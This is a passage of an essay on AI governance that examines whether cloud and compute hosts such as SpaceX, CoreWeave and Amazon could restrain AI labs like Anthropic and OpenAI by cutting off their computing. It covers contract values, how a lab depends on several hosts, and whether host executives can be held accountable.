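SpaceX would give up a great deal of money by cutting Anthropic off. Musk has also mentioned a more ordinary reason for wanting the computers back, that SpaceX might need them if computing became very scarce. When the deal began, his own lab was running on Colossus 2, and Anthropic was getting all of Colossus 1's capacity, more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). If SpaceX took the computers back, outsiders would have trouble telling whether Musk was protecting humanity or his own lab.

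### What a host would lose

A host that refuses to serve a lab may lose its most important customer. SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $818 million and an operating loss of about $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to its listing documents. Anthropic originally agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or $3.75 billion a quarter, which is more than four times that revenue. The companies have since expanded the arrangement. Anthropic's prospectus says it expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which it expected in December 2026, and up to $120.5 billion in total, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. At that monthly rate, Anthropic's quarterly payments would be about eleven times the AI business's first-quarter revenue.

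If CoreWeave refused to serve OpenAI, it would risk losing its $22.4 billion in contracts with the lab. The financing document that mentions one of these contracts suggests that CoreWeave's lenders are also counting on OpenAI's payments and would object to a shutdown. Amazon had no comparable reason to keep hosting Parler, and Microsoft kept most of its Israeli business when it cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry.

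A host can refuse a lab more easily when other labs are short of computing, because it can rent the machines to one of them. Musk has said that SpaceX is discussing such rentals with other companies. CoreWeave also has a partial fallback. Through 2032, its shareholder Nvidia must buy any capacity that CoreWeave's customers don't use, under an agreement worth $6.3 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). The agreement would replace only part of the business CoreWeave gets from OpenAI.

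Some hosts also own part of the lab they serve. Google reportedly holds about 14% of Anthropic, according to the newsletter The State of AI. Anthropic's May 2026 funding round included $15 billion from large cloud companies, $5 billion of it from Amazon (Askayo, 2026, *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift in*). Anthropic has also promised to pay Amazon at least $110 billion for computing by April 2036. If Amazon cut Anthropic off, it would lose those sales and reduce the value of its stake in Anthropic. Conversely, OpenAI was due to receive $350 million of CoreWeave's stock under their first agreement, which CoreWeave announced in March 2025 (CoreWeave, 2025).

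An investor has gentler ways to influence a lab than cutting off its computing power, and it may learn things that a hosting company would not. But Microsoft was both host and investor when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, and its job offers strengthened his position against the board.

### Labs with several hosts, or none

Anthropic has deliberately spread its computing among Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and other providers, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. It added CoreWeave in April 2026, and CoreWeave's chief executive called the deal a "multibillion-dollar contract" in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026). Labs use several providers to protect themselves against delays and price rises, but this also protects them if one host refuses to serve them on ethical grounds.

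The harm from a single refusal depends on the host's share of the lab's computing and on the other hosts' spare capacity. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The $120.5 billion committed to SpaceX is about 15% of that, but SpaceX's contracts end in 2029 while Amazon's run to 2036, so SpaceX's share over the next few years is probably larger. When Anthropic made the SpaceX deal, it was so short of computing that it had been limiting its customers' use. Losing SpaceX's machines would therefore slow Anthropic considerably but not stop it.

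Independent hosts, like separate crews, are unlikely to all refuse at once. They also compete, so a customer refused by one company can become a sale for another, as Unit 8200's reported plan to move from Microsoft to Amazon shows. A chief executive who needed only a modest amount of computing for a secret project could take the project to whichever host asked the fewest questions.

Other labs have no outside host to refuse them. Google DeepMind belongs to a company that runs its own data centers, and the company that owns xAI also owns the Colossus data center. So a separate host can restrain Anthropic and OpenAI more easily than Google or Musk, while Musk's company can withdraw computing from Anthropic. OpenAI already wants to build some of its own data centers, and demands from hosts about its conduct would give it another reason to do so.

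### Who holds the host accountable

Smith told Microsoft's employees that the company was "not a government or a country" and that, like any company, it decides which products and services to offer. That discretion is dangerous because, if a handful of companies can stop an AI lab, their unelected executives have power over a technology that millions of people use. Many people objected to Amazon's decision about Parler for this reason. The conservative blog Legal Insurrection, in *Court denies Parler request for injunction against Amazon Web Services* (2021), called Amazon's justification a pretext and part of a broader campaign against Donald Trump. The blog also quotes the judge's reminder that Parler had not made a free speech claim, since the First Amendment restricts only the government. The public, unlike a host's customers, has no contract to sue over.

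Just by threatening a shutdown, an executive at a hosting company could get early access to a lab's models, a stake in the lab or its silence about his own conduct. The threat would be worst from someone who also ran a competing lab, as Musk does.

A host's power is still narrower than a lab leader's. A host that only rents out computers can stop a model but can't readily use it, and confidential computing makes the model harder to copy. Seizing power with AI requires an AI that keeps working, so a lab's leaders pose a greater coup risk than an ordinary host does, though a shutdown could badly hurt the businesses and hospitals that rely on the lab. This argument does not apply to a host with its own lab, which could use the recovered chips itself.

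The lab's leaders may not be much better supervised than the hosting company's. Zvi concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that its founders will largely control the company as long as enough of them stay, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust meant to safeguard its mission. A hosting company that can refuse to serve the lab adds an outside check that such a structure lacks, even if its own executives are no more accountable.

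CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI deals with the problem of unaccountable hosts by leaving the decision to suspend service to courts and government agencies. Those can make mistakes too, and a president who wanted to force a lab to obey him could put pressure on its host. But courts and agencies must normally cite a law, and the lab can appeal. The practical weakness is that the regulator whose demand justifies a suspension must have authority over CoreWeave or its affiliates, so an agency that supervised only labs would probably not qualify. It would have to get a court order directed at CoreWeave, or CoreWeave would have to argue that the agency's demand was one of the "government actions" that excuse it from providing the service. A legislature that wanted hosts to help enforce its AI laws could solve this by giving the agency authority over data centers as well as labs.
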